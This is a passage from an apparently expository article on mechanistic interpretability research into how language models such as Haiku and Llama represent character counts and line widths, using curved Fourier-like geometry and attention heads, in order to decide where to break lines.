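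Even a random process gives waves. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus independent noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk in very many dimensions, component $k$ traces a cosine with $k$ half-waves over the length of the walk and explains a share

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

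of the variance. The first six components together explain 91 percent. The corresponding figure for Haiku's counts is 95 percent, so the small number of components is poor evidence for an efficient code. The good fit of the Fourier waves is also weak evidence, because PCA would find something close to sine waves in any smooth series.

Researchers in other fields have run into the same problem. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's finding that PCA produces oscillating components from brain signals that are merely smooth or shifted in time. In the LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard*, a researcher recalls plotting the output of a sampling algorithm and mistaking the curve for a hidden bias, then finding that random walks give similar pictures. One reader suggested shuffling the data many times and checking whether the original has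 larger eigenvalues than the shuffled versions. But shuffling also destroys the similarity between neighbors, so a random walk would pass this test. Another reader warned against dismissing such curves as artifacts, since their turning points sometimes coincide with real stages of a process.

Waves much shorter than the range are harder to dismiss as products of PCA, but they may still carry no usable information. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 in every language model examined. The same periods appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 wave than a transformer trained on the same data, yet a linear probe could not recover the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings better than chance. A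 period-10 wave shows that the average vectors for the ten last digits differ, but if the vectors for numbers with the same last digit vary even more, the groups overlap.

Averages hide such variation, and the curve in Haiku is drawn through averages. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, give the same warning about their own method: a clean curve through the mean for each value doesn't establish that individual tokens lie near it. Their results also limit the PCA objection. In two Gemma models and one Qwen model, they averaged the activations for numbers of each order of magnitude, from units to hundreds of millions. Capturing 90 percent of the variance in these means took four or five components, and the means showed no clear order, even though a linear probe could partly recover the magnitude. PCA therefore produces a neat curve from an ordered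 quantity only if neighboring values have similar vectors.

### A period of about 155 characters

The objection matters most for a finding from the open-weight models. Sinii and Balagansky plotted the mean activation for each character count in the plane of the first two principal components and measured its angle around the origin. They then fitted a straight line to the angle as a function of the count, which gives the number of characters per full turn. (They label these periods in tokens, but their index counts characters.)

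| Model | Fitted period | $R^2$ of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 154.7 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3 8B | 154.2 | 0.977 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 155.1 | 0.930 |
| GPT-2 | 177.1 | 0.894 |

All the text had lines of up to 150 characters, and Sinii and Balagansky point out that a period of about 155 matches this length. The models may have a representation that cycles once per line, but waves that are a by-product of PCA would also match the line length, because their periods follow the sampled range.

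Applying the same straight-line fit to the horseshoe of Diaconis and colleagues gives a period of about 1.2 times the range, or about 180 characters for 150 counts. In the exact solution of Karkada and colleagues, the fitted period shrinks as the reach of similarity shortens, and approaches 1.0 times the range, or 150 characters. All four periods in the table lie between these limits. In the short-reach case, the total turn from the first count to the last approaches 290 degrees. Llama's average step of 1.94 degrees adds up to 289 degrees over the line, which is very close to that limit.

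The fitted periods are therefore not evidence that the models use a fixed cycle. Longer lines would provide a better test. If the models had a fixed cycle of about 155 characters, the counts in 300-character lines would go around it nearly twice. If the period were a by-product of PCA, it would instead stretch to between 300 and 360 characters. For historical years, Karkada and colleagues report that the shape of the curve hardly depends on the chosen start and end years, so that curve also stretches to fit the range plotted.

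### Evidence that does not depend on PCA

The objection does not apply to the similarity between neighboring counts, because PCA produces a smooth curve only if that similarity is already in the data. If the mean vectors were unrelated, capturing them would have taken far more than six components.

Ringing is also not an artifact of PCA, because it is a pattern in the similarities between vectors, which can be computed without PCA. In a random walk, after subtracting the overall mean, the inner product between two points falls steadily as they get further apart. It becomes negative but never becomes positive again. In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found that similarity does become positive again at larger distances in the mean activations, the probe weights and the decoder directions of the dictionary features. The probes are the weakest evidence of the three, because training a classifier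 to separate neighboring counts could itself produce negative weights beside each peak. Neither the means nor the decoder directions come from a procedure designed to separate counts.

The ringing also grows stronger with depth, as expected from the Fourier calculation. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes after each of the first four layers and compared their similarities around counts of 30, 60, 90 and 120. With each layer, the central peak became narrower and the rings beside it became higher. Confining a peak to a few dimensions removes its fast waves. A narrow peak depends on those waves more than a broad one does, so removing them leaves larger rings.

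This is good evidence that Haiku represents the count with a small number of waves of comparable strength, but weaker evidence that it does so for lack of space. A model might also use only a few waves because attention heads can rotate such a curve with a simple linear map, and the similarities would ripple in the same way.

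## How attention heads build the character count

Computing that "called" ends 42 characters into its line requires the length of each token and a way to add up the lengths since the last newline. Haiku's embedding matrix encodes the token lengths, and attention heads in the first two layers do most of the adding.

### Token lengths in the embedding

Every token has a fixed length, so a model can store that length in the token's embedding. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's embedding vectors over all tokens of the same length, from 1 to 14 characters, and applied PCA to the averages. The first three components explain 70 percent of the variance. The averages lie roughly on a circle in the first two components and oscillate along the third as token length increases.

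If the 14 averages were unrelated, three components would capture only about 23 percent of the variance, so tokens of similar length do have similar embeddings. The circular shape is weaker evidence, because PCA tends to produce a curve from any ordered series of this kind.

The dictionary also contains features for short, medium and long tokens. Their ranges overlap, and some common tokens activate none of them. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the dictionary represents each of those tokens with features specific to that token, which encode its length along with its other properties.

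### How a head that averages can count

Totaling the token lengths is harder than looking them up, because an attention head outputs an average rather than a sum. Its attention weights sum to one, and the average length of three tokens is about the same as the average length of thirty. If a head spread its attention evenly over the line, its output would reflect what kind of words the line contains but not how many.

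The newline provides a way around this. Gurnee and colleagues describe a toy model with a single head, which puts all its attention on the last newline by default. Each token after the newline then takes a fixed share $\alpha$, so that after $j$ tokens the newline keeps $1 - \alpha j$. The newline contributes nothing to the output, and a token of length $\ell_t$ contributes a vector of that length in a fixed direction $u$. The output is

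$$\sum_t \alpha\, \ell_t\, u = \alpha\, c\, u ,$$

where $c$ is the character count. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the head could count exactly on lines of up to 50 tokens, after which it would have no attention left to hand out.

A token that absorbs attention in this way is called an attention sink. Sinks are common in language models, and *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) explains them using a task in which the model should act only when a certain trigger appears. Any single-layer model that does this almost without error must put nearly all its attention on one fixed token at every position without a trigger, because the softmax does not let a head attend to nothing. The sink in that task is the first token of the text, and attending to it has no effect. The newline in the toy model also contributes nothing, but its share of the attention shrinks as the line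 grows, which makes counting possible.

Haiku doesn't use the toy model as it stands. The toy model's output is a ray, which has resolution problems, and one head would have to cover the whole line.

### What a real head writes

Attention affects Haiku's representation of the count about four times as much as the MLPs do, so Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of their analysis. They focused on five heads in the first layer (layer 0) and found that each one keeps attending to the newline for a different number of tokens.

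Two numbers describe such a head. For the first $s$ tokens of a line, it attends only to the newline. After that, its attention spreads over the most recent tokens, up to a maximum of $r$. What it writes depends on how much attention is still on the newline. While all of it is, the head writes a count of about $s \times 4$, since 4 characters is roughly the average length of a token. Once none of it is, the line must be at least $s + r$ tokens long, and the head writes about $(s + r) \times 4$. In between, it mixes the two. If $p$ is the share of attention on the newline, the estimate is roughly

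$$\hat c \approx 4\,\big[\,s + (1-p)\,r\,\big] + \text{a correction for token length}.$$

With $s = 4$ and $r = 8$, the estimate on the second token of a line, where $p = 1$, is 16 characters. On the eighth token, if half the attention has moved off the newline, the estimate is 32, which is 8 tokens of 4 characters each. From the twelfth token on, it stays at 48 however long the line becomes. A head like this is therefore informative only between the fourth and twelfth tokens. A line of 150 characters has more than 30 tokens, so counting the rest requires other heads with larger offsets.

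The head corrects its estimate based on the tokens it attends to, lowering the estimate if they are shorter than average and raising it if they are longer. Most of the heads also attend somewhat more to long tokens than to short ones.

To see these effects in the weights, Gurnee and colleagues took the average embedding $E_t$ of tokens with length $t$, passed it through a head's OV circuit, and compared the result with the probe $P_c$ for each character count:

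$$P_c^\top\, W_O W_V\, E_t .$$

A positive value means attending to tokens of length $t$ raises the evidence for a count of $c$. For all the heads shown, the effect changes sign at a token length of around 4 characters. The mean token length is about 4.5 characters and the median is 4, so the heads respond to whether a token is longer or shorter than usual.

L0H1 (layer 0, head 1) is close to the example with $s = 4$ and $r = 8$. It attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens.

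| Where L0H1 attends | Counts it favors | Counts it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| The newline | 5 to 20 | 30 to 80 |
| Tokens of average length | about 40 | |
| Short tokens (under 4 characters) | 10 to 35 | above 40 |
| Long tokens (5 characters or more) | above 40 | 10 to 35 |

The first row makes sense because a head whose attention is still on the newline is at most about three tokens into the line. Three tokens total about 15 characters and rarely more than 30. The second row shows how rough the formula is. It predicts a default of 48 characters with $r = 8$ and 32 with $r = 4$. The actual default is 40, which Gurnee and colleagues explain as about eight tokens of about five characters each, including spaces. The formula is better read as an approximate summary of how the heads behave than as an exact calculation they perform.

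### Why the curve needs several heads

When Gurnee and colleagues plotted the average output of each layer 0 head against the character count, each head's output moved along what looked like a ray. Averaged over many lines, a head's output is a mixture of two vectors, one from the newline and one from a typical stretch of text, and any weighted average of two vectors lies on the straight segment between them. The length correction could add a second direction, but in L0H1 it acts along nearly the same line, because short tokens push the estimate toward low counts much as the newline does.

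The summed output of several heads can trace a bending path if the heads write in different directions and change at different places in the line. Suppose one head's output moves along a direction $u_1$ between the 4th and 12th tokens, and a second head's output moves along a perpendicular direction $u_2$ between the 12th and 24th. The sum first moves along $u_1$, then turns 90 degrees to follow $u_2$. If the two ranges overlap, the corner becomes a rounded bend. Each further head can add another turn, so five heads can produce a winding path in up to five dimensions even though each contributes only a straight piece.

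Summing the heads' outputs also improves resolution. L0H1 alone gives nearly the same output at 60 characters as at 120, but the outputs of heads with larger offsets still change over that range, so the sum changes too.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the accuracy of the summed estimate by using the count whose probe responds to it most strongly as the prediction. This prediction has an $R^2$ of 0.93 for the five layer 0 heads and 0.97 for eleven heads from layers 0 and 1 together. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, these values would mean typical errors of about 11 and 7.5 characters, compared with about 5 for the linear probe on the whole residual stream. The eleven heads therefore account for most of the residual stream's information about the count, and the MLPs may supply some of the rest.

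### How layer 1 refines the estimate

Heads in layer 1 also respond to token length, but the vectors they read include a first estimate of the count, which layer 0 has added to the embedding at every position. Gurnee and colleagues compared layer 0's count probes with layer 1's through the OV circuits of the layer 1 heads, and found that these heads use the first estimate to write the second.

The output of a single layer 1 head is visibly curved. A head can't bend a straight line by itself, so its input must already have been curved. The outputs of the layer 1 heads add up to a curve that winds more tightly and separates neighboring counts better. This step is less fully explained than layer 0, because there is no simple formula for how a layer 1 head weighs the earlier estimate against the token lengths.

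Other models may need more layers to build the count. In the seven open-weight models that Sinii and Balagansky probed, the layer where the count was easiest to read ranged from 3 to 18. Haiku's estimate also keeps getting more precise after layer 1, so a later peak is not by itself evidence of a different algorithm.

### Misleading the counting heads

If the heads measure a line's length from the token they attend to, text that shifts their attention should disrupt the measurement. Gurnee and colleagues found such text by looking at what the counting heads do in other kinds of document. Some of these heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one. In git diffs, which list the changes made to a file, they attend from the newline to the string "@@" instead. Diffs use "@@" to separate line numbers from the code that follows, so it is a reasonable place to start counting.

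The researchers then put "@@" into the aluminum passage, where it has no meaning, without changing the line's length. The heads now attended to the "@@" as well as the newline, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break properly.

To test whether any odd string would have this effect, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different two-character sequences in the same place, half of them a repeated character. The original probability of a newline was 0.79. Most insertions changed it moderately and left the newline as the top prediction, and repeated characters disrupted the prediction no more than mixed pairs did. A few sequences lowered the probability much more, and most of these were code or delimiters, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". The drop in newline probability correlated with how far each insertion shifted the attention of the counting heads, though they do not give a coefficient.

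The correlation fits the proposed mechanism, but it could have another explanation. Strings like "}}" suggest that the text is code, and a model may be less likely to wrap code than prose. The shift in attention could then be a side effect. To distinguish between these explanations, one could leave the string in place, restore the original attention pattern, and see whether the newline probability recovers.

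In a second experiment, the researchers asked Haiku which of two pieces of text was shorter. Inserting "@@" into one of them could change the answer, and the effect did not depend on the order of the options. It reversed when the text after the "@@" was longer than the other option, as one would expect if Haiku were measuring from the "@@" and ignoring what came before it. A reluctance to wrap code can't explain this result, because the task involves no line breaks.

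In the aluminum passage, Gurnee and colleagues show attention shifting at the newlines, where the model measures completed lines. This part of the test is therefore more direct evidence about the line width than about the character count at "called".

### How the model combines earlier lines

Haiku seems to measure complete lines much as it counts the characters in the current one. At each newline, a set of heads estimates the number of characters since the previous newline. Only some of these heads also help count the current line. Gurnee and colleagues think the two sets differ because heads that rest their attention on the last newline have to do so differently when the current token is itself a newline.

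The researchers did not determine how the model gets from several line lengths to one width. They mention two possibilities, the longest line so far and a moving average that favors recent lines. The four complete lines of the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 have 34, 40, 39 and 37 characters. The longest line gives the correct width of 40, while a moving average that gives each new line half the weight ends at 37.5. An average will nearly always be too low because few lines fill the available width, but the model could compensate by adding a few characters. A document that switches from 80 characters per line to 50 would distinguish the two rules, because the maximum would stay near 80 while the average moved toward 50.

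Predictions improve as the model sees more lines, but this is weak evidence about the rule. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the first line break predicted by Llama 3.1 8B fell from the correct width. The average error was 13.5 characters overall, and 32.9 when the model had seen only one to three earlier lines. Fine-tuning the model on line-breaking reduced the error with one to three lines to 6.8, so those few lines must contain most of the necessary information. The original model may do badly on them because it has not yet treated the text as wrapped, rather than because it estimates the width poorly.

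In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts with two random strings of equal length, followed by a third. They replaced the activations at the closing delimiters of the first two strings with activations from a prompt whose strings were shorter. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, even though the longer strings were still in the text. The delimiters evidently store the length, as newlines do in Haiku. But the experiment gave both delimiters the same length, so it can't show how the model combines them. Giving them different lengths would show whether the model uses the longer length, the more recent one or something in between.

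## How attention compares the count with the line width

At "called" in the aluminum passage, Haiku's residual stream holds a character count of about 42. The model stores the length of each completed line at the newline that ended it, where Gurnee and colleagues found a separate family of dictionary features for lines of different lengths. To work out how much room is left, the model compares the two quantities using attention heads called boundary heads, which attend to the last newline when the count comes close to the line width.

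Gurnee and colleagues found the first of these heads by tracing its attention scores back to pairs of features. The largest contributors were a feature at the newline for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters and a feature at the current token for counts from 35 to 50. The head seemed to match each count with a slightly larger width.

### Twisting one curve onto another

Write $p_i$ for the vector that represents a count of $i$ and $q_k$ for the vector that represents a width of $k$. A head twists the count curve if, for every count $i$, its score

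$$p_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, q_k$$

is highest at the width $k = i + \varepsilon$, where the offset $\varepsilon$ is roughly the same for all counts. With an offset of 5, the head matches a count of 45 with a width of 50, and a count of 95 with a width of 100. Its score therefore peaks when 5 characters remain, whatever the width.

To look for this pattern in Haiku's weights, Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for line width, like the ones they had trained for character count. They multiplied the count probes by the boundary head's $W_Q$ and the width probes by its $W_K$, then compared every count with every width. In the residual stream, before this multiplication, each count is most similar to the equal width, but the cosine similarity never exceeds about 0.25 (an angle of 76 degrees). The two curves have the same order but lie mostly in different directions. After the multiplication,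 each count best matches a slightly larger width, with a similarity close to 1. The same comparison using a randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no structure.

A similarity near 1 would mean little by itself, because a head that projected everything onto a single direction would give 1 or −1 for every pair. The better evidence is that the best-matching line width rises with the character count and stays slightly above it.

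The same head can handle any line width, because the offset is a property of its weights. It also doesn't need the separator to be a newline. Gurnee and colleagues note that the method works for double newlines or vertical bars, since the QK circuit sets the offset and the OV circuit separately copies what kind of separator it is. (The "twist score" of Bassi and Tomar measures something else, namely how much a head distorts the distances between values, and a pure rotation would score zero.)

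### Why a straight line gives no peak

Suppose a model represented both quantities along straight lines, with vectors $i\,a$ and $k\,b$. Whatever matrices the head used, its score would be

$$(i\,a)^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,(k\,b) = c\, i\, k ,$$

where $c$ is a constant. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this product only rises as the line gets longer, so there is no natural threshold. At a width of 50 and a count of 45, $ik$ is 2,250. A line with a width of 150 reaches the same product at a count of 15, when 135 characters remain. Adding constants to the vectors doesn't help. For any given count, the score would still be a straight-line function of the width, so its maximum would always be at the largest or the smallest width.

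A peak requires a bend, though the curve need not be periodic. The expression

$$-(k-i-5)^2 = -k^2 + 2k(i+5) - (i+5)^2$$

has its peak at the right place, and a head could compute it from vectors that contain a constant, the number and its square. These vectors lie on a parabola. But the square of 150 is 22,500, so the parabola has the same trouble with long vectors as the ray, only worse. A circle also bends, and all its vectors have the same length.

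A model could also compare the count with the line width if it represented each along a straight line. An attention head could always attend to the last newline and copy the width to the current token, where a later layer could subtract one number from the other by reading them with opposite signs. The argument about dimensions therefore explains why a model needs curves if it compares two quantities through attention scores, but not why it should compare them that way.

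### A worked example

Take a circle with a period of 160 characters, close to the periods of about 155 that Sinii and Balagansky fitted to three open-weight models. A count or width of $z$ has the vector

$$u(z) = \Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi z}{160},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi z}{160}\Big),$$

so each character corresponds to 2.25 degrees. A rotation $R$ by 11.25 degrees moves every point forward by five characters, and $R\,u(i) = u(i+5)$. If the head's QK matrix applies this rotation to the count before comparing it with the width, the score is

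$$u(k)\cdot R\,u(i) = \cos\frac{2\pi(k-i-5)}{160} .$$

This score depends only on the difference between width and count. At a width of 50, the score is 1 at a count of 45, as intended, but it is still 0.92 at a count of 35, when 15 characters remain.

The peak is broad because a cosine is nearly flat at its top. Adding a second circle, which the counts go around twice in 160 characters, and a third, which they go around three times, makes the peak narrower. Five characters correspond to 22.5 degrees on the second circle and 33.75 degrees on the third, so the head rotates each circle by a different angle. If the circles are the same size, the score is the average of the three cosines. At a count of 35, the cosines are 0.92, 0.71 and 0.38, so the score is 0.67.

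| Characters remaining (width 50) | Count | Score with one circle | Score with three circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 15 | 35 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 45 | 5 | 0.00 | −0.33 |

The extra circles also lower the score at the start of long lines, where the first circle alone can score high far from the line's end. At a width of 150 and a count of 1, 149 characters remain, but the first circle has nearly come around again and its score is 0.81. The average over three circles is 0.27. Doubling the period of a single circle to 320 would bring the score down to −0.95, but would make the peak even broader, with a score of 0.98 when 15 characters remain. With several waves in the curve, the slow ones can rule out distant values while the fast ones separate nearby values.

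A head could also sharpen the peak of the one-circle score by using larger weights. Near the peak, the three-circle score falls 4.7 times as fast, so multiplying the one-circle score by 4.7 would make it equally sharp there. This scaling would also multiply the effect of any noise in the activations by 4.7.

### What the softmax does to the scores

How much attention the newline receives depends on what else the head could attend to. Suppose that the head multiplies the scores in the table by 10, and that all other positions together compete like a single position with a fixed score of 7. These numbers are only for illustration. At the peak, the newline's score is 10, and its share of the attention is

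$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+e^{7}} \approx 0.95 .$$

When 15 characters remain, the newline's share of the head's attention is 0.90 with one circle and 0.43 with three. When 25 remain, it is 0.001 with three circles but 0.52 with one, so the head with one circle would give the newline about half its attention in the middle of a 50-character line.

The same calculation shows why ringing does little harm. Since both curves ring, the head's scores do too, and some widths far from the right one get a score above zero. In the earlier five-dimensional example, points on opposite sides of the circle had a similarity of 0.2. Multiplying by 10 gives a score of 2, which gives the newline less than 1 percent of the attention. Gurnee and colleagues credit the softmax with making Haiku robust to these secondary peaks. But if no other token had a reasonably high score, the newline would get most of the attention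 even at a score of 2.

### Which curves allow a twist

Rotating a circle by a fixed angle moves every count on it forward by the same amount. For most curves, no single matrix does this. With 150 counts in six dimensions, a matrix that moves each count five places forward has to map 145 pairs correctly in all six coordinates. That gives 870 equations, but the matrix has only 36 entries to adjust, so an arbitrary curve is very unlikely to have such a matrix.

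Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, worked out which curves do satisfy them. Their subject is how the brain represents position. They call a representation $g$ actionable if every shift $\Delta$ has its own fixed matrix $T(\Delta)$ that works from any starting point:

$$g(x+\Delta) = T(\Delta)\,g(x).$$

For a position $\theta$ on a closed loop, they show that $g$ must be a sum of waves,

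$$g(\theta) = a_0 + \sum_{d=1}^{D} \big(a_d \sin n_d\theta + b_d\cos n_d\theta\big),$$

where each $n_d$ is a whole number and the vectors $a_d$ and $b_d$ say how the waves mix. Each wave takes up two dimensions, one for its sine and one for its cosine, and $T(\Delta)$ rotates each pair by its own angle. The three circles in the worked example are a case of this with $D = 3$, and they fill six dimensions.

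Character counts have two ends, so other curves are possible. A parabola works because $(z+5)^2 = z^2 + 10z + 25$ is a weighted sum of $z^2$, $z$ and 1. An exponential works because a shift only rescales it. But if all the vectors must have the same length, only sines and cosines work.

The Fourier curve that Gurnee and colleagues used to explain ringing has the required form, because a matrix can move it along itself. They start from $n$ vectors in $n$ dimensions, where shifting every coordinate by one place turns each vector into the next. This shift leaves the similarity matrix unchanged, so it still works after projection onto the strongest components, provided that the projection keeps the sine and cosine of each wave together. A matrix generally cannot do the same for the points that settled on a sphere in their simulation, because the forces between those points do not favor a curve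 with this property.

A single boundary head could work without the curves having the special form. Widths have their own vectors, separate from those for counts, so training could in principle have made the width curve a displaced copy of the count curve, even if the shape were irregular. That would work for one head with one offset but not for several heads with different offsets, because the width curve can have only one built-in displacement. Haiku has several such heads, which is a better reason than any single head to think that its curves have the special form.

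It is less clear why the representations have this shape. A reader of *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* suggested that a helix lets an attention head look back N tokens by applying the same rotation at every position. On this view, training favors the shape because attention heads can use it. Work by Karkada and colleagues suggests that the shape might arise even if attention heads had no use for it, because statistics that depend only on the distance between two values already produce Fourier waves.

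If dilation places higher counts closer together on the curve, a slide by a fixed distance covers more characters at high counts than at low ones. On a logarithmic scale, for example, the slide that takes 45 to 50 also takes 135 to 150, so an offset of 5 characters becomes 15. Gurnee and colleagues summarize each head by its average offset, which gives little information about how much the offset grows along the line. Detecting the boundary earlier on long lines would do the model little harm, as long as other heads located it precisely.

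### Why one boundary head is not enough

A boundary head's response rises as the end of the line approaches, peaks, and then falls, so it takes most values twice. Gurnee and colleagues found that the head they label boundary head 0 gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. These cases call for different decisions, because a ten-letter word fits only when 17 characters remain.

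Several heads with different offsets remove the ambiguity. Suppose one head responds most strongly at 11 characters remaining and another at 5, and that each response falls linearly to zero 12 characters from its peak. The two responses are then as follows.

| Characters remaining | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first head alone gives 0.5 at both 17 and 5. Together, the heads give three different pairs of values. If the heads write in different directions, the sum of their outputs follows a path that bends within a plane.

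Haiku's boundary heads behave much like this. Gurnee and colleagues plotted each head's output in the plane that holds 92 percent of the variance for characters remaining. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, and each varies most over a different range:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output varies most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

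Head 0's output changes little between 10 and 15, as expected near its peak, while those of heads 1 and 2 vary over that range. The three outputs sum to a two-dimensional curve along which the values are evenly spaced.

The boundary heads build this curve the way the counting heads in layer 0 build the character count, by adding nearly straight pieces that point in different directions. Gurnee and colleagues found one boundary head, predicted that there must be others to supply the curvature, and then found them. This supports the geometric account more strongly than a description made afterward would, though it is only one successful prediction. The model has several sets of boundary heads in different layers, usually with about three heads each and similar relative offsets within each set. Dunefsky and colleagues later found three heads with overlapping ranges in a Llama model that counts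 down to the end of a sentence.

Not every head shifts the counts in the same direction. Of three heads that Gurnee and colleagues compared in more detail, one lines up each count with the equal width, one with a larger width, and one with a smaller width. The last is useful even though a line should never be longer than the limit, because the newline stores the length of an actual line, which can fall well short of the limit. In the wrapped Gettysburg Address, for example, the second line is six characters longer than the first. Even when the count never reaches the value that produces this head's strongest response, the response keeps rising until the end of the line, so each distance from the end produces a different output.

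In the aluminum passage, the two completed lines have 49 and 47 characters, and the limit is 50. With a count of 42, the model could calculate that 5, 7 or 8 characters remain, depending on whether it uses 47, 49 or 50 as the width. All three lead to the right decisions for "aluminum" and "tin". For a word of six or seven letters, the choice of width could change whether the model starts a new line.

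### Deciding whether the next word fits

The boundary heads activate dictionary features about a third of the way through the model. These features respond to the approaching end of the line regardless of the next word, so they can't determine on their own whether the line should break. Later in the model, Gurnee and colleagues found features that combine the distance to the end of the line with the next word. Break predictors raise the probability of a newline, and activate only if the likely next token is too long for the remaining space. Break suppressors lower that probability, and activate when the token would barely fit.

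In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature is a break predictor. Its two largest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature that responds to the boundary. The break predictor raises the probability of the newline and lowers that of "aluminum".

To find the geometry behind this step, the researchers averaged activations about 90 percent of the way through the model for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. They found that the two sets of averages lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces and curve only moderately.

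In an idealized version with no curvature, $r$ characters remaining is the vector $r\,u$, and a next token of length $\ell$ is the vector $\ell\,v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and have length one. The residual stream contains their sum, and a single direction reads off the difference:

$$(v-u)\cdot(r\,u+\ell\,v) = \ell - r .$$

The model should break the line when this is positive. For "aluminum", it is 9 − 8 = 1, and for "tin", it is 4 − 8 = −4. In the plane spanned by $u$ and $v$, the cases that call for a newline and the cases that don't lie on opposite sides of a straight line. (Gurnee and colleagues write the condition for a break with the sign reversed, which describes the cases where the word fits.)

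If both quantities were represented in the same direction, the model could read only their total. Eight characters remaining with a nine-character word would then look the same as nine remaining with an eight-character word, although only the first calls for a break. Any two different directions, perpendicular or not, would allow a flat boundary between the cases that call for a break and those that don't. Even exactly opposite directions would work, because adding quantities represented that way gives their difference. Perpendicular directions also let the model read either quantity without interference from the other. But two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the near-orthogonality is poor evidence that training produced it for the sake of this decision.

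The moderate curvature matters more. Suppose that reading along some direction gives $g(r)$ for the characters remaining and $f(\ell)$ for the token length, and that the model breaks when $f(\ell) > g(r)$. For the boundary to be right in every case, a token of length $r$ must fit and one of length $r+1$ must not, so

$$f(r) \le g(r) < f(r+1)$$

for every $r$. Both functions can bend, but they have to rise together. A curve that wound around several times would be hard to read in this way. Haiku can avoid the winding here because it has only about 15 values to tell apart instead of 150, which is also how Gurnee and colleagues account for the simpler shape.

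### How well the flat boundary works

A plane in a three-dimensional projection separates the two cases for averages from 1 to 15. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same plane to individual tokens in real data and obtained an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen token that should be followed by a line break scores higher than a randomly chosen token that should not. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1.

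Some of the error comes from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and some from Haiku mispredicting the next word. Each token's label is the true next word, even when Haiku predicted a different one.

An AUC of 0.91 also allows many mistakes, because most tokens do not end a line. Suppose one token in twenty does, and the scores for line-ending tokens and for other tokens follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold halfway between the two averages would catch about 83 percent of the line breaks but also flag about 17 percent of the other tokens, so roughly four out of five flagged tokens would not end a line. Haiku places newlines far more accurately than that, so the plane can only be part of what it uses.

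This account does not cover words that span several tokens. Suppose 10 characters remain on the line and the next word is split into tokens of 6 and 8 characters. The first token fits but the word does not, so a rule based only on the next token would start the word and run past the limit. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model must have an additional mechanism for such words, which they could not identify. Some evidence suggests that the model takes into account more than the next token. Haiku's vocabulary includes tokens that add no characters, such as one that capitalizes the first letter of the next token, and break predictors sometimes activate for these when the token after them is too long. Punctuation raises a similar problem. If "aluminum" ends the sentence, the period has to fit on the line too, so the word needs ten characters instead of nine.

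Another gap is how the model handles uncertainty about the next word. If 8 characters remain and the model gives "aluminum" a probability of 0.6 and "tin" 0.4, the ideal prediction is a newline with a probability of 0.6. A model could do this by moving the probability of every word that is too long to the newline. The words that fit would then keep their relative probabilities. To test this in Haiku, the researchers compared its predictions at the ends of lines with its predictions for the same text without newlines. The two distributions were quite different, but the comparison is not conclusive, because removing the newlines also changes what kind of document the text appears to be. Some break predictors and suppressors do lower the probability of long tokens in general, in addition to changing the probability of the newline. That would help when the model's prediction of the next word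 is wrong, since any word that continues the line has to be short enough to fit.

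## Whether the model uses the curve: intervention tests

The evidence for curves and twisting comes mostly from inspecting activations and weights without changing them. In an intervention, researchers change part of the residual stream while the model is running and see how its predictions change. This helps distinguish three claims about the character count that are easy to confuse. The first is that a probe can decode the count from the activations. The second is that the subspace containing the count affects behavior, so removing or altering it makes the model break lines in the wrong places. The third and most demanding claim is that the model computes with the curve itself, for example by rotating it, so that its shape matters as well as the information it carries.

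### Decoding a count the model may not use

Todd and colleagues found that a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B predicts the character count best at layer 5, with an $R^2$ of 0.86. If the counts were spread evenly over the range they used, 20 to 150, the typical error would be about 14 characters, compared with about 5 in Haiku. Three principal components explain 96.8 percent of the variance of the mean activations for counts from 1 to 150. Two of them trace a rotation, and the third rises almost steadily with the count.

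Models often state the wrong count even when a probe predicts the right one. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a probe's rounded prediction was correct at least 96.8 percent of the time on each of four counting tasks given to Qwen3-8B. The paper attributes the model's wrong answers to a failure to route the count to the output. Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can*, also found that the count could still be decoded when two larger models answered wrongly. The mean activations for neighboring counts were three to six times closer together at high counts than at low ones.

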